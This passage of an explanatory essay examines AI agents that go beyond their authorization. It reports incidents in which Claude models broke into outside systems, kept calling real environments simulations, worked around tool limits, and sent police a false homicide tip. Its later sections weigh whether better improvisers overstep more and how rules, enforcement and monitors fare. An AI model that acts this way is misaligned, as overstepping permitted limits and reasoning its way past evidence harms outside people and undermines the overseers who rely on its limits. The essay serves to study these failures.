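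Anthropic identified recklessness and biased reasoning in the models' behaviour. The models kept trying to solve the exercise even when this could do harm, and they tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. An agent with these tendencies is poorly suited to judge whether a step failed because of a fault or a refusal, since it will tend to choose the interpretation that lets it continue.

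The individual incidents differed in ways that matter for the distinction between obstacles and limits:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was in scope, partly because it could reach the company's systems. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was not authorized, the model went ahead much less often.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abort the task and couldn't.
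- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. Making the evidence clearer hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then built simulated tests based on these and similar incidents. One test recreated an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, a kind of situation that AuthorizationBench leaves out. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real work.

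In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 with internet access, which it had deliberately allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organizations.

The cases Anthropic disclosed in October were milder and closer to everyday work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that obtained data reserved for people with a token or paid account, and models that got around limits on their own tools. In most cases, a model that met a restriction worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the September cases.

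In one of the October cases, which did not involve a blocked step, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent an invented tip through a police department's form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other acts, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the instructions had listed the dangerous acts they could think of and missed this one. The police marked the tip as spam, but they still had reason to object. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

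These incidents don't establish how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for the September assessment and found no other case of similar severity. The four incidents also took place in tests that lacked the safeguards of Anthropic's released products, and the models' task was to break into something.

### Whether a better improviser is a riskier one

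Incidents like these suggest an argument against making agents better at improvising:

1. The better an agent is at improvising, the more ways it finds to reach a goal after its plan fails.
2. Some of those ways go beyond what the user and other people have permitted.
3. Nobody can prohibit each of them in advance, because nobody has thought of them yet.
4. The agent chooses among the ways it finds by how well they serve the goal.
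5. So a better improviser will overstep more often.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, and the police tip is a good example of the third. But the conclusion depends heavily on how the agent chooses. Suppose that each workable idea has a 20 percent chance of being unpermitted, independently of the others. The results for three kinds of agent are as follows:

| Workable ideas | Uses only permitted ideas: has to stop | Picks an idea at random: oversteps | Prefers unpermitted shortcuts: oversteps |
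|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20% | 67% |

An agent with no ideas never oversteps, so the argument is right that this kind of harm requires some skill. But once an agent can come up with ideas, more skill increases the risk only if the agent prefers unpermitted ideas to permitted ones. It often will, because skipping an approval saves time. If an agent uses only permitted ideas, more skill reduces the risk, because the agent will rarely have to choose between overstepping and giving up.

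AuthorizationBench offers some evidence that how often an AI system oversteps can vary independently of its skill. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 completed almost equal shares of the tasks, but GLM overstepped about 1.5 times as often. Across all 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, task completion did not correlate with overstepping. This is weak evidence about improvisation, because nearly all the combinations completed over 80 percent of the tasks and none of the tasks required an invented solution.

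#### Learning what is permitted

One reply to the argument's fourth premise is that training can change how an agent chooses. Anthropic found that models trained in more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour showed less biased reasoning on a separate test. The fall in the rate of severe harm from about 80 to 30 percent in the recreated exercise also suggests that newer models need not be worse in this respect. But 30 percent is still high, and Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It also hadn't anticipated these incidents in its tests before release. Good results on known cases therefore offer limited reassurance about improvised actions.

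#### Stating what is permitted

Users can also state their limits as rules about consequences, which can cover actions nobody foresaw. Yan tested such rules in the simulated day. One group approved or refused each of the assistant's actions. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the others to the user. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

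People who wrote rules blocked only 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the request. The group that decided on every action blocked 60 percent, and the group with the automatic reviewer blocked 54 percent, although the gap between the rules and the reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, so the rules themselves caused few of the failures.

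If a user agrees to buy a lounge pass, the purchase is authorized in the ordinary sense, even though Yan counts it as going beyond the task. It is more worrying that people approved the same actions more readily when they had written rules (67 percent) than when they had to decide on everything (40 percent). Participants with a "never" rule didn't see the request, which could explain part of that gap, but not why the group with written rules blocked less overall. Having written rules may have made people less careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

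The rules also had gaps, since five of the 18 actions matched none of the four consequences and ran automatically. In the courier example, a "never" rule on sending information might stop the agent from giving the document to the colleague, but it would also block delivery by the ordinary courier. None of the four rules clearly covers using another employee's account.

#### Enforcing what is permitted

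A firm can enforce limits without relying on the agent's judgment by withholding a tool, restricting it to certain uses, or making some actions wait for a person's approval. This works well for known dangers, such as large payments, but less well for improvised acts that use ordinary tools, because a messaging tool can't easily detect whether a message to a colleague reveals something confidential.

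Programs that enforce rules also make mistakes. Yan built one that used a language model to sort tools by their consequences. In a simulation with "never" rules, it let through 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. However, monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

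Enforcement also causes more steps to fail, and an agent that treats each failure as a fault will look for a way around it. Refusal messages should therefore make clear that the step was blocked deliberately. "The finance department has capped bookings at this price. Ask them for an exception" is much harder to misinterpret than "Price not accepted". Opus 4.7's response to added clues suggests that clearer messages could help, at least with some models. The agent also needs a permitted way to stop, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked.

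#### An agent that always stops

The safest agent by the argument's standard would stop whenever a step failed. It would never borrow an account, but it would also never book courier B or even retry the first booking. A user would soon have to take over so many tasks that the agent would be of little use, or would switch to one with fewer restraints.

An agent that stops only at limits has to recognize them, and it will sometimes be wrong. But the agent in the courier example has to give up or overstep if it thinks only of the borrowed account. If it also thinks of the colleague, it can send the user a question at two o'clock, an hour before the colleague leaves.
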